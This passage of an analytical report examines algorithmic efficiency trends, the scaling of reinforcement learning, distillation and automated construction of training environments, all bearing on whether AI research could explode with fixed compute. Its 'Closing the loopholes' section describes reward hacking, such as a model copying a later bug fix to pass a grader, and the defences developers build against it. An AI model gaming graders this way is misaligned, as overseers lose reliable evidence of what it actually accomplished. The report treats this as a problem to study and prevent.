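Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and replacing the recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Making both changes raised efficiency about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

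This supports Millidge on the direction of the effect, but it is weaker evidence about leading models. Small models have little capacity, so junk in the training text hurts them more than it hurts large models. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to be trained on the same text many times. The benefit of cleaner data may therefore shrink as models get larger. Most of the text collections were different selections from the same crawl of the web, so the experiment did not test the synthetic and expert-written data that Millidge stresses.

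Patel and Han's total of 1.57-fold a year, well below the usual threefold, probably misses recipe gains that appear only in larger runs. They point out that much research on model design has gone into keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which doesn't reduce the compute a small run needs.

### Innovations that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such gains could explain the historical record in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained modern Transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) at a range of small sizes and compared the compute each design needed to reach the same loss. LSTMs are the kind of language model that Transformers began to replace in 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a Transformer can use all the earlier tokens directly when it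 processes each new one.

In the first version of the paper, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The revised version gives 7.9 and 29 at about the same points. The advantage grows because the two designs improve at different rates. Above a floor that neither can get below, the LSTM's loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.067), where C is training compute, and the Transformer's in proportion to C^(−0.093). Setting the two losses equal shows that the saving grows as

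C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28,

with C standing for the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage, even if nobody discovers anything new.

A second innovation also helps more as training runs grow. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more data. Under that rule, a developer with 100 times the compute would train a model about 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that model size and data should each grow about tenfold instead. The two rules perform much the same in small runs, but the newer rule's advantage increases in larger ones.

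Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the size of leading models. The first version of the paper estimated a total gain of over 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction. The revised version extends the curves only to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical figure for notable models in 2023, and estimates a gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers contributes 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. Because these gains multiply, it is natural to compare their logarithms, and by that measure the two innovations account for 88% of the total.

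The measured pace of progress depends on the model used as the baseline. Suppose a developer adopts a mixture-of-experts design (a Transformer that runs only part of its network for each token) and trains it with more compute every year. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this design is twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at every scale. The developer's efficiency then grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but doesn't grow relative to an ordinary Transformer.

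Forecasts often ignore the possibility that algorithmic gains depend on scale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for instance, multiplies annual gains of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from higher spending and threefold from better algorithms to get roughly tenfold annual growth in effective compute. If algorithmic gains do depend on scale, the threefold figure would fall once hardware stopped improving and spending stopped rising.

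### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, far fewer than a leading model has. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so an estimate at 10²² or 10²³ extends the curve by at least five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the slopes grow large over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two innovations made up most of the gain across that range.

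The test may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap. The paper includes no experiments on data and doesn't cover RL or anything after 2023. Historical records can't settle the question either, because when Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues let the exponents α and β in their equation vary, it fitted the data almost as well as the version with fixed exponents.

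Other evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the effect of scale. Tillman's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, 2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models keeps growing with compute. One estimated a sevenfold advantage at 10²² FLOP and the other a twentyfold advantage at 10²⁰ FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues used a constant twofold advantage in their calculation.

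### What each explanation does to r

Faster past progress implies a higher r, the returns to software research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, the threshold for an explosion. With Ho's tenfold figure and the same growth in effort, r would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1.

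Scale dependence lowers r. Suppose half the doublings in past software progress happened only because training runs were growing. If training compute had stayed constant, the same research effort would have produced half as many, so r would be half as large. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that this "could very plausibly block" an explosion. The table applies this calculation to the range of Ho's estimates.

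| Measured software progress | r if none of it needed growing training compute | r if half of it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3× a year | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10× a year | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 50× a year | 3.6 | 1.8 |

With Ho's best guess, the two corrections almost cancel, leaving r close to the threshold. But this shortcut, which overstated r for Stockfish, works only if both growth rates are steady and come from the same period. Ho's figure reflects recent progress, and research effort may have sped up too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than threefold a year, the figures in the first column are too high.

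The figure of one half is also a guess, although Tillman's calculation from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper gives a similar number. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling every seven months, for a developer whose training compute followed the historical trend. For a developer that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Almost all of the smaller gain came from the switch to Transformers, which can happen only once.

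Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r, 1.2, already includes a reduction for past gains that depended on larger hardware, so halving it would count much of that effect twice.

If better data produced most of the gains, the limit on training compute may matter less, since better data can improve a model without a larger training run. According to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher cited by Patel and Han, many past improvements in data came from work that automated researchers could do by trial and error, training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. Whether AI can keep improving data beyond what human experts supply is a separate question. The gains from better data may also depend on scale, since filtering seems to help large models less than small ones.

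### Ho's conclusion and its critics

After the review, Ho thought a software intelligence explosion was less likely than before, but still possible. Ho gives about a 15% chance that software efficiency would improve 100,000-fold in a year once AI has automated AI research. Ho reasons that an explosion would need large gains at constant training compute, and that people would probably have found those gains already if they were easy to find.

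But people have had little reason to look for algorithms that work well without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected training runs to grow. If compute were fixed, AI systems doing research could turn to ideas that human researchers had neglected. Cunningham and colleagues also illustrate the pessimistic case with an extreme model, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't increase capability until the developer gets more compute. Nobody has shown which view is closer to the truth.

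Tillman adds that scale dependence weakens any forecast based on past rates, including pessimistic ones. Larger training runs may make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, so an explosion that began after a further build-up of chips could have more ideas to draw on than researchers have today. Even a fixed stock of chips leaves some room for larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. A developer could therefore enlarge those runs several-fold, but only once and only by cutting back on experiments.

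Ho's argument also rests on evidence about pretraining. Tillman expects RL to depend on scale as well, because training can't reinforce success at a task the model never completes, but knows of no experiment that measures the effect. Some results published since Ho's review, such as Magic's cheap base model and the modest training runs behind most of the 2026 Claude models, are hard to reconcile with the idea that training compute strongly limits progress. Developers can evidently still make large gains without larger final runs, even if the compute totals omit some of what went into those gains.

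## Are reinforcement-learning gains really compute gains?

Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 points on the AECI, Anthropic's index of capability, while their pretraining loss barely changed. Much of this improvement may have come from extra compute at stages that pretraining figures don't cover, even though it looks like a pure software gain. o3 went through more than ten times as much RL as its predecessor o1, and both write much longer answers than GPT-4o. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could repeat only the software part of the gain.

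### Where RL spends compute

An RL run consists largely of the model's long attempts at tasks, each of which yields very little information. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 48 mathematics problems for a typical update of the model's weights, with 16 attempts at each problem and up to about 14,000 tokens per attempt. The model could write about 11 million tokens per update and receive only 768 right-or-wrong grades. In pretraining, by contrast, the model learns from its prediction of every token.

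During RL, the training program compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem, so a problem that the model solves in all 16 attempts, or in none, contributes nothing to the update. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

RL also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, because a model must generate its attempts one token at a time. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in RL and 15–35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, a developer that split its FLOP equally between the two stages would need twice as much chip time for RL as for pretraining.

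### RL's share of training compute

Leading developers rarely publish how they split compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL). The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model. Its RL took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also cite an increase in RL compute from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4, similar to OpenAI's. From a chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, Ord concluded that the model's RL compute roughly matched its pretraining compute. In October 2025 he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

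The evidence for 2026 is patchy. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the code-editor company Cursor used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. The post claims that this is now true of frontier developers generally, but it cites DeepSeek-R1 in support, and the figure for R1-Zero suggests the opposite. Microsoft AI (2026) describes RL runs of thousands of steps for its MAI-Thinking-1 project, in which it trained separate specialist models for scientific reasoning, for coding and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that complete post-training at the frontier is fast becoming too expensive for most groups, as pretraining was at the start of 2023.

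Anthropic's figure of under 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models includes RL, according to a Twitter clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the figure covers only "most" models. For the others, RL must have used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a total that was unremarkable for a frontier model by 2025.

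### A scaling law for RL

Khatri and colleagues propose an equation for how a model's score rises with RL compute, for a given base model and a given set of training problems:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

- R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed, on problems held back from training, after the developer has spent an amount C of RL compute.
- R₀ is the score before RL.
- A is the ceiling, the score that the run would approach with unlimited compute.
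- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the score rises around that midpoint.

If R₀ is 0.30, A is 0.70 and B is 1, the score at C = C_mid is 0.30 + 0.40 / 2, or 0.50. At ten times C_mid, it is 0.30 + 0.40 / 1.1, or about 0.66.

| RL compute | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 0.34 | – |
| 1 × C_mid | 0.50 | 0.16 |
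| 10 × C_mid | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 100 × C_mid | 0.70 | 0.03 |

The last tenfold increase adds 90 times C_mid of compute but barely raises the score. If B were 2, roughly the value Khatri and colleagues found for their best recipe, the score would already reach 0.70 at ten times C_mid.

A better recipe can lower C_mid or raise B, so that the model reaches a given score with less compute, as if the developer had bought more chips. It can also raise A, which lets the model reach scores that the old recipe would not have reached with any number of chips. Both are fully software gains, and a developer could still make them if its stock of chips stopped growing.

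### What moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for their experiments, mostly training a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to the early part of each run and checked whether it predicted the rest. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000.

Several choices changed the ceiling, including the loss function (the formula that turns scores into changes in the weights) and numerical precision. The chips that generate the attempts and the chips that update the weights run different programs, which calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches of problems and longer answers also raised it, though both slowed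 progress at first. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and beat the 8-billion-weight model's best score with a sixth of the RL compute.

Other choices mainly affected efficiency. Sending each new version of the weights straight to the chips that generate attempts reduced their idle time, so the model approached roughly the same ceiling sooner. Khatri and colleagues also include in this group the order of the problems and how the program averages and rescales scores.

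Design choices do not divide cleanly into those that raise the performance ceiling and those that improve efficiency. Reversing one choice at a time in the finished recipe, ScaleRL, hardly changed the ceiling, even when that choice was the loss function or the precision fix. Most of the differences were in efficiency. A component that greatly improves a poor recipe may add little to a good one, which suggests that some of the large gains came from fixing faults and that a developer can make those gains only once.

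The experiments were also small by industry standards. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, which use 100,000 GPU-hours in half an hour. It is therefore unclear whether the curve holds at frontier scale, but a leading developer could do many RL runs of the size academics can study without adding chips.

### Straight lines before saturation

Some researchers in 2026 fitted a simpler, log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount to the score:

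R(C) = R₀ + B_lin × log(C / C_ref).

Here C_ref is a reference amount of compute, R₀ is the score at that amount, and B_lin is the slope. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two laws are nearly the same over the middle of the curve. In the worked example above, the score rises by 0.16 from 0.1 to 1 times C_mid and by another 0.16 from 1 to 10 times C_mid. A straight line through those points would predict a score of 0.83 at 100 times C_mid, well above the ceiling of 0.70.

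Cheng and colleagues trained Alibaba's 14-billion-weight Qwen3 base model in two separate runs, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics with some coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps and then extended the runs to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run flattened out, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions were good for mathematics and less reliable for coding and planning. Meta has reported log-linear gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model, but a published chart may show a straight line only because the developer stopped training before the scores began to level off.

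Even if a log-linear law holds without flattening, progress slows for a developer with a fixed number of chips. If one month of RL raises a score by some amount, a second gain of that size requires ten months of RL in total, and a third requires a hundred. Faster progress would have to come from better training recipes.

RL's returns also depend on the base model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied compute in both pretraining and RL, and fitted a joint law for how pretraining changes the later RL curve. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the larger model had a higher ceiling. Together, these results suggest that some gains credited to RL depend on compute used in pretraining.

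### Ord's argument

In October 2025 Ord argued that RL turns compute into capability very inefficiently, and that its main benefit is to let models make good use of longer answers. He started from two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1, which plot scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. In one chart, about 100 times as much compute per answer raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. In the other, about 100 times as much RL raised it only from 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much RL.

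OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this rule. Across o1 and o3, RL compute grew about 10,000-fold while the score on a version of AIME rose from 26% to 88%. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same performance, and that o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5 on two other tests. He assumed that each model had ten times as much RL as the one before, so a tenfold increase in RL was worth about a threefold increase in answer length.

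Ord used earlier estimates that using 1,000 times as much compute per answer improves a model about as much as using 100 times as much pretraining compute. If RL compute must grow by the square of the increase in compute per answer to produce the same gain, then matching the hundredfold increase in pretraining compute that used to separate GPT models would take a million times as much RL compute. This figure is uncertain because it comes from combining two rough estimates and extrapolating them far beyond the data.

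The argument about answer length is stronger. In an early comparison of a base model with its reasoning version, Ord found that RL helped somewhat at a fixed length, but that most of the gain came from answers about 30 times as long. RL training uses compute once, while longer answers use more of it on every task. If each AI researcher writes 30 times as many tokens per task, the same chips can complete only about a thirtieth as many tasks. Longer answers are still worthwhile when one good answer is more useful than 30 poor ones, as is often true in research, but the gain requires more compute per task and so isn't a pure software improvement.

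RL can also save compute at run time. Cheng and colleagues compared how often a model solved a problem on its first attempt with how often it did so at least once in 1,024 attempts. On most of the mathematics tests, RL raised the first-attempt rate but lowered the 1,024-attempt rate. The model had become more likely to choose a method it could already use, so it needed fewer attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised the first-attempt rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt rate from 34% to 51%. In this case, RL enabled the model to solve problems that the base model had usually failed to solve even with 1,024 attempts.

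### Replies and later results

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL gains come largely with longer answers but doubts both of Ord's conclusions. The estimate of RL's slope relies on a handful of points from charts whose horizontal axes have no numbers. RL recipes also differ a great deal. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. RL was a small part of OpenAI's costs in 2024, so the company had little reason to economise on it, and its early curves probably understate what a careful developer could achieve.

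Ord has accepted that information efficiency alone cannot explain RL's shallow slope. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining per piece of information, its curve would shift to the right on a logarithmic chart without getting flatter. Ord points to growing answer length as part of the reason for the slope. DeepSeek-R1's answers lengthened roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If answers keep growing like that, 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. A developer could reduce the problem by limiting answer length.

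The AECI scores that Kaplan published provide another check on Ord's estimate, since they cover both RL and pretraining scaling. OpenAI's o3 scored 6.5 points more than o1 after a little over ten times as much RL. GPT-4.5, with roughly ten times the pretraining of GPT-4, scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. Ord's estimate implies that a tenfold increase in RL should be worth about a third of a tenfold increase in pretraining, but here it was worth about two thirds. The comparison is crude, because o3 differed from o1 in more than the amount of RL, GPT-4o is not GPT-4, and the tests were not run in the same way for every model. Still, it suggests that RL scales worse than pretraining, but by less than Ord estimated.

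Long answers have become cheaper too. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve roughly 27% of the problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability generally falls five- to tenfold a year. Part of that decline comes from better chips and would stop if hardware stopped improving. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks overstate the abilities of the small models responsible for some of the savings.

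Developers may be able to benefit from long answers without training on them. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes recent models that keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they ever did in training. This yields more improvement from each unit of RL, but it also increases the dependence on run-time compute that worried Ord.

### The one-off scale-up

Ord's strongest point, which does not depend on the slope, is that expanding RL took little extra compute because it started so small. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a developer can increase RL compute a hundredfold while only doubling the total.

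| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total, relative to pretraining | Growth in the total from the last tenfold increase in RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.09× |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.8× |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 5.5× |

Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, the next hundredfold increase in RL compute would take a little over three years. Without new chips, that increase would be impossible. A developer could still raise RL's share of training compute from half to nine tenths, but that would multiply RL compute by only 1.8 and leave pretraining with a fifth of its former compute.

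Ord thought in October 2025 that developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold since its first use in language models, while at most doubling the total cost of training. Much of the progress of 2024 and 2025 therefore depended on an expansion that nobody can repeat for so small an increase in cost. Estimates of r, the returns to software research, that draw on those years without correcting for this will be too high for a world with fixed compute.

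If cheap expansion had explained all the gains, progress should have slowed once it ended. In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company's best models on Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. He suggests that both speed-ups may have come from the adoption of large-scale RL, which happened later at Anthropic. That would weaken the case that AI coding assistants caused Anthropic's speed-up.

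But a one-off increase in compute should have produced a temporary burst, and both companies' trends stayed steeper after the jump. Either the expansion is still under way or something else has taken over, possibly renewed progress in pretraining, better recipes or better practice tasks. Very large RL runs are unlikely to explain all of Anthropic's progress, given the modest totals for most Claude models, unless those models learned from larger ones.

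### The teacher's compute

In distillation, a large model (the teacher) writes worked answers, and a smaller one (the student) learns to imitate them. Suppose the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the student took 10²⁴. Producing the student then took 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, plus whatever the teacher used to write the answers. But if the student performs almost as well as the teacher and only its own training is counted, it looks a hundred times as efficient. The same problem arises when models are pretrained on synthetic data.

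How much of the teacher's compute to count toward each student depends on how many students the developer trains with it. If 100 students learn from the same teacher, each one's share is 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings the total per student to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still a fiftyfold saving. Each additional student takes little compute once the teacher has been trained, but the developer needs the teacher's full compute before training any students.

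This may affect the best evidence that frontier models can be trained with little compute. Nesov speculates that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, the total of under 10²⁶ FLOP covers only the last stage of a process that used more compute. Anthropic has not published enough to confirm this or rule it out. Such totals also leave out experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs used a minority of research compute at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, as at OpenAI. The ScaleRL study, a small public example, used at least four times as many GPU-hours in total as its largest run.

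A developer with a fixed stock of chips, though, has already used the compute needed to train its existing teacher models. Distilling them would let it run more copies with nearly the same ability, which counts as an increase in the level of software in the feedback argument. Distillation alone would not produce a model better than its teacher, and Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle, a serious fault in a system meant to replace a researcher.

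### What would survive with compute fixed

Better recipes would keep their value, whether they raise the performance ceiling or help models reach it sooner. So would training that shortens answers without making them worse, and distillation from existing models. AI researchers could look for more of all three, and it would help that many useful RL experiments are small. It is uncertain how many more they would find, because several of the largest known gains came from fixing mistakes.

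If total compute were fixed, the tenfold and hundredfold increases in RL compute would stop, except for what a developer could take from pretraining, experiments or customers. Longer answers could still bring gains, but they would leave enough compute for fewer AI researchers. More RL compute and longer answers probably account for a large part of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3, but no one outside OpenAI can say how large. A direct test would apply the 2024 and 2026 training recipes to the same base model, with the same RL compute and the same limit on answer length. No frontier developer has published such a test.

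Better practice tasks could matter more than any of these. The ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' equation applies to a fixed set of problems, and their runs repeatedly used the same 53,000 or so. New and harder tasks could give the model more to learn on the same chips, if people or AI systems can make enough of them.

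## Can AI build the training environments and data itself?

By late 2026, AI systems could do every step of building RL environments for some kinds of computer work, but developers still relied on skilled people for the best tasks. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) reports that in May, Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to make tasks and environments full-time. The feedback loop would be stronger if AI could do their work.

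### Choosing a task and building the workspace

Bug-fixing tasks are the easiest training tasks to build automatically, because GitHub holds a huge archive of past fixes. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public project that started from 450,000 proposed code changes. Its software discarded changes that lacked tests or a clear description of the problem. A language model then worked out how to install each program, and the software ran the tests with and without the human fix. Fewer than one in twenty of the changes remained, leaving 21,336 tasks. In another project, SWE-smith, a model planted bugs in working code, and the project kept only those that made an existing test fail. *CLI-Gym*, one of the systems covered in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), has agents break a working computer system to produce examples of faults.

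No comparable archive exists for office work, so suppliers hire people from each profession to describe its tasks. According to Kan and colleagues, experts asked to invent tasks hard enough for a leading model often produce contrived ones. Recordings of people at work are more realistic. Meta has therefore started recording its employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements, and suppliers are trying to get similar recordings from investment banks and law firms.

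The workspace for an office task is often a copy of a website or program, filled with realistic data. A January 2026 Epoch AI article by Barber and Denain drew on interviews with 18 people at AI developers and environment suppliers. One researcher complained that suppliers used AI carelessly to write these copies, which produced buggy sites that were useless for training.

Models had more success later in the year, with more checking. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, used only open models to fill simulated personal computers with websites, services and files. One of them, GLM-5.2, invented a few dozen people, planned their activities day by day, and wrote programs to create the records each day would leave. The software kept a day's records only if two separate runs produced the same result. People still supplied some of the starting material, since the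 15 websites were copies another team had already made.

### Writing the grader

Tests can grade most code, but much office work has no single right answer, so a person or a language model usually grades it with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In January 2026 people still wrote most rubrics. By July, according to Kan and colleagues, a model could draft nearly all of a rubric from thousands of recordings of people doing roughly the same task. A person still had to review the draft and set the weights, which determine what the trained model will prioritize.

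People also build faulty graders. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of bug-fixing problems, and an audit of 138 of its tasks found real faults in 59.4%, according to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). A grader that rejects correct work does more damage in training than in a benchmark, because the model learns to avoid correct solutions.

Wang and colleagues replaced human review with a test of whether three automated evaluations agree. Their generating model writes a grader, a set of yes-or-no checks on the final state of the computer, and an attempt must pass every check to succeed. Agents built from three open models and six scaffolds then make six attempts at the task, half of them with hints. A language model that reads the record of each attempt and an agent that inspects the computer also judge whether the attempt succeeded. If either disagrees with the grader on any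 attempt, the task goes back for revision. This catches many careless errors, but language models both write and check the grader, so they may share a misunderstanding of what the task requires.

### Setting the difficulty

Since RL needs a mix of successes and failures, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested discarding a task once the model solved it about 70% of the time. A set of tasks therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, and someone has to make harder ones.

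Building training environments has become slow work for people. Kan and colleagues report that Mechanize, a supplier of coding tasks, pays its software engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects one good task a week from each. That is about $8,000 in salary per task.

Measuring difficulty is already automatic, because the only reliable method is to let a model try the task many times. Some projects also automate adjusting the difficulty. In *SCALECUA* (2026), one agent proposes computer tasks and two others review them. The agents also receive the attempts and success rates of the model being trained. When that model has mastered several similar tasks, such as edits to the same spreadsheet, the agents combine them into a longer task. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) starts from existing tasks and makes each one harder, easier or different, depending on what the model can currently do.

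Simply asking a model for a hard task does not work well. *AutoGym* (2026) warns that tasks written in a single pass often have complicated wording but are easy for a model of similar ability. They also tend to lack a definite solution, so somebody has to establish the right answer afterwards.

### Closing the loopholes

RL can also strengthen tricks the designer did not intend, a problem the American standards agency NIST calls reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may find the later version of the code and copy the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said achieving this took "many many iterations".

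AI can do much of the searching for loopholes, since every attempt at a task also tests its grader. Because language models tend to agree with what they are told, Wang and colleagues also test whether a model's judgement of an attempt holds up when it is given a false report of the outcome. Human engineers still work out why a model found a loophole and how to redesign the task. The problem returns with each generation of models, because a stronger model may find tricks that none of the agents used for testing could.

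### Prices and spending

| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel, January 2026 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain, January 2026 |
| Typical task | $200–2,000 | Barber and Denain, January 2026 |
| Decent coding task for a leading developer | Over $5,000 | Kan and colleagues, July 2026 |
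| Record of a complete piece of work, in China | Up to about 10,000 yuan | 硅星人, November 2026 |

A developer that wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much. The best coding tasks were priced above $10,000 by July 2026, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a report on a discussion among SemiAnalysis analysts.

Estimates of total spending are rough. willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* put payments to outside suppliers at about $7 billion a year in mid-2026, while the SemiAnalysis discussion put developers' data budgets for the year at more than $10 billion. The figures for Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, are firmer. According to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier. About 91% of that came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor paid roughly two thirds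 of it to contractors.

Compute costs far more than data. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some compute is also used for data work. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions guesses that this share is around 20%, which would come to billions of dollars at each large developer.

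Training a model on a task can cost as much as buying the task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assumed that each training run makes 64 attempts at a task, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. Each run would then spend $480 on the task, or $2,400 over five runs. They concluded that developers would be foolish to save money on tasks. They published the argument through Mechanize, which sells expensive tasks, but task prices have since risen much as they predicted.

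### The case for automation

Building environments is mostly writing and testing code, which current models do well. The work is also easy to do in parallel. *SCALECUA*'s agents ran on more than 100 workers at once, and one team's mistakes do not delay the others. A developer can test an environment by running it, then train a small model on the new tasks to see whether the model improves. 硅星人 reports that developers already run such training tests on the data they buy, and blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be bad.

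The most important tasks for a software-only explosion are those of AI research itself. A developer can see where its own systems fail at this work and build practice tasks for those weaknesses, without having to persuade another company, such as a bank, to share its records. In the early stages, its own researchers can check the results.

Automation would also remove the worst problem in managing human experts. One founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and controlling quality were hard, though finding experts was not especially hard. A researcher asked how anyone could be sure that contractors weren't using language models to do the work. A developer that runs the models itself can at least see what they did and apply the same checks to every task.

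Generating environments with AI could cost far less than buying them. With each of the four methods compared in *Envs-FORGE*, a model used between 2.3 and 2.9 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments. Each environment therefore took less than 30,000 tokens, which would cost under 50 cents at the token price that Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu used. These environments are much simpler than the tasks that sell for $5,000, but a model could use thousands of times as many tokens on each one and still cost less than that.

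### What generated tasks have achieved

Some of the best public evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, whose software produced 341 tasks, some taking more than 100 steps. They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 35 billion and 4 billion weights, on these tasks alone. Both models improved substantially on all eight outside benchmarks, which covered web browsing and other computer use.

The tasks were also hard for much stronger models than the open ones that made them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved only about 60%. This fits the common argument that creating a problem is easier than solving it, because the generating model can explore the computer, decide on the answer and then write the question. Some of Astra's failures may be due to undetected faulty graders, but even a success rate of 80% would leave the model something to learn.

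Counts of generated tasks overstate how many are good for training. *SCALECUA*'s agents generated more than 24,000 tasks with working graders, of which nearly 3,000 were high quality for RL. If only one task in eight is worth training on, the developer also uses compute to generate and test the other seven.

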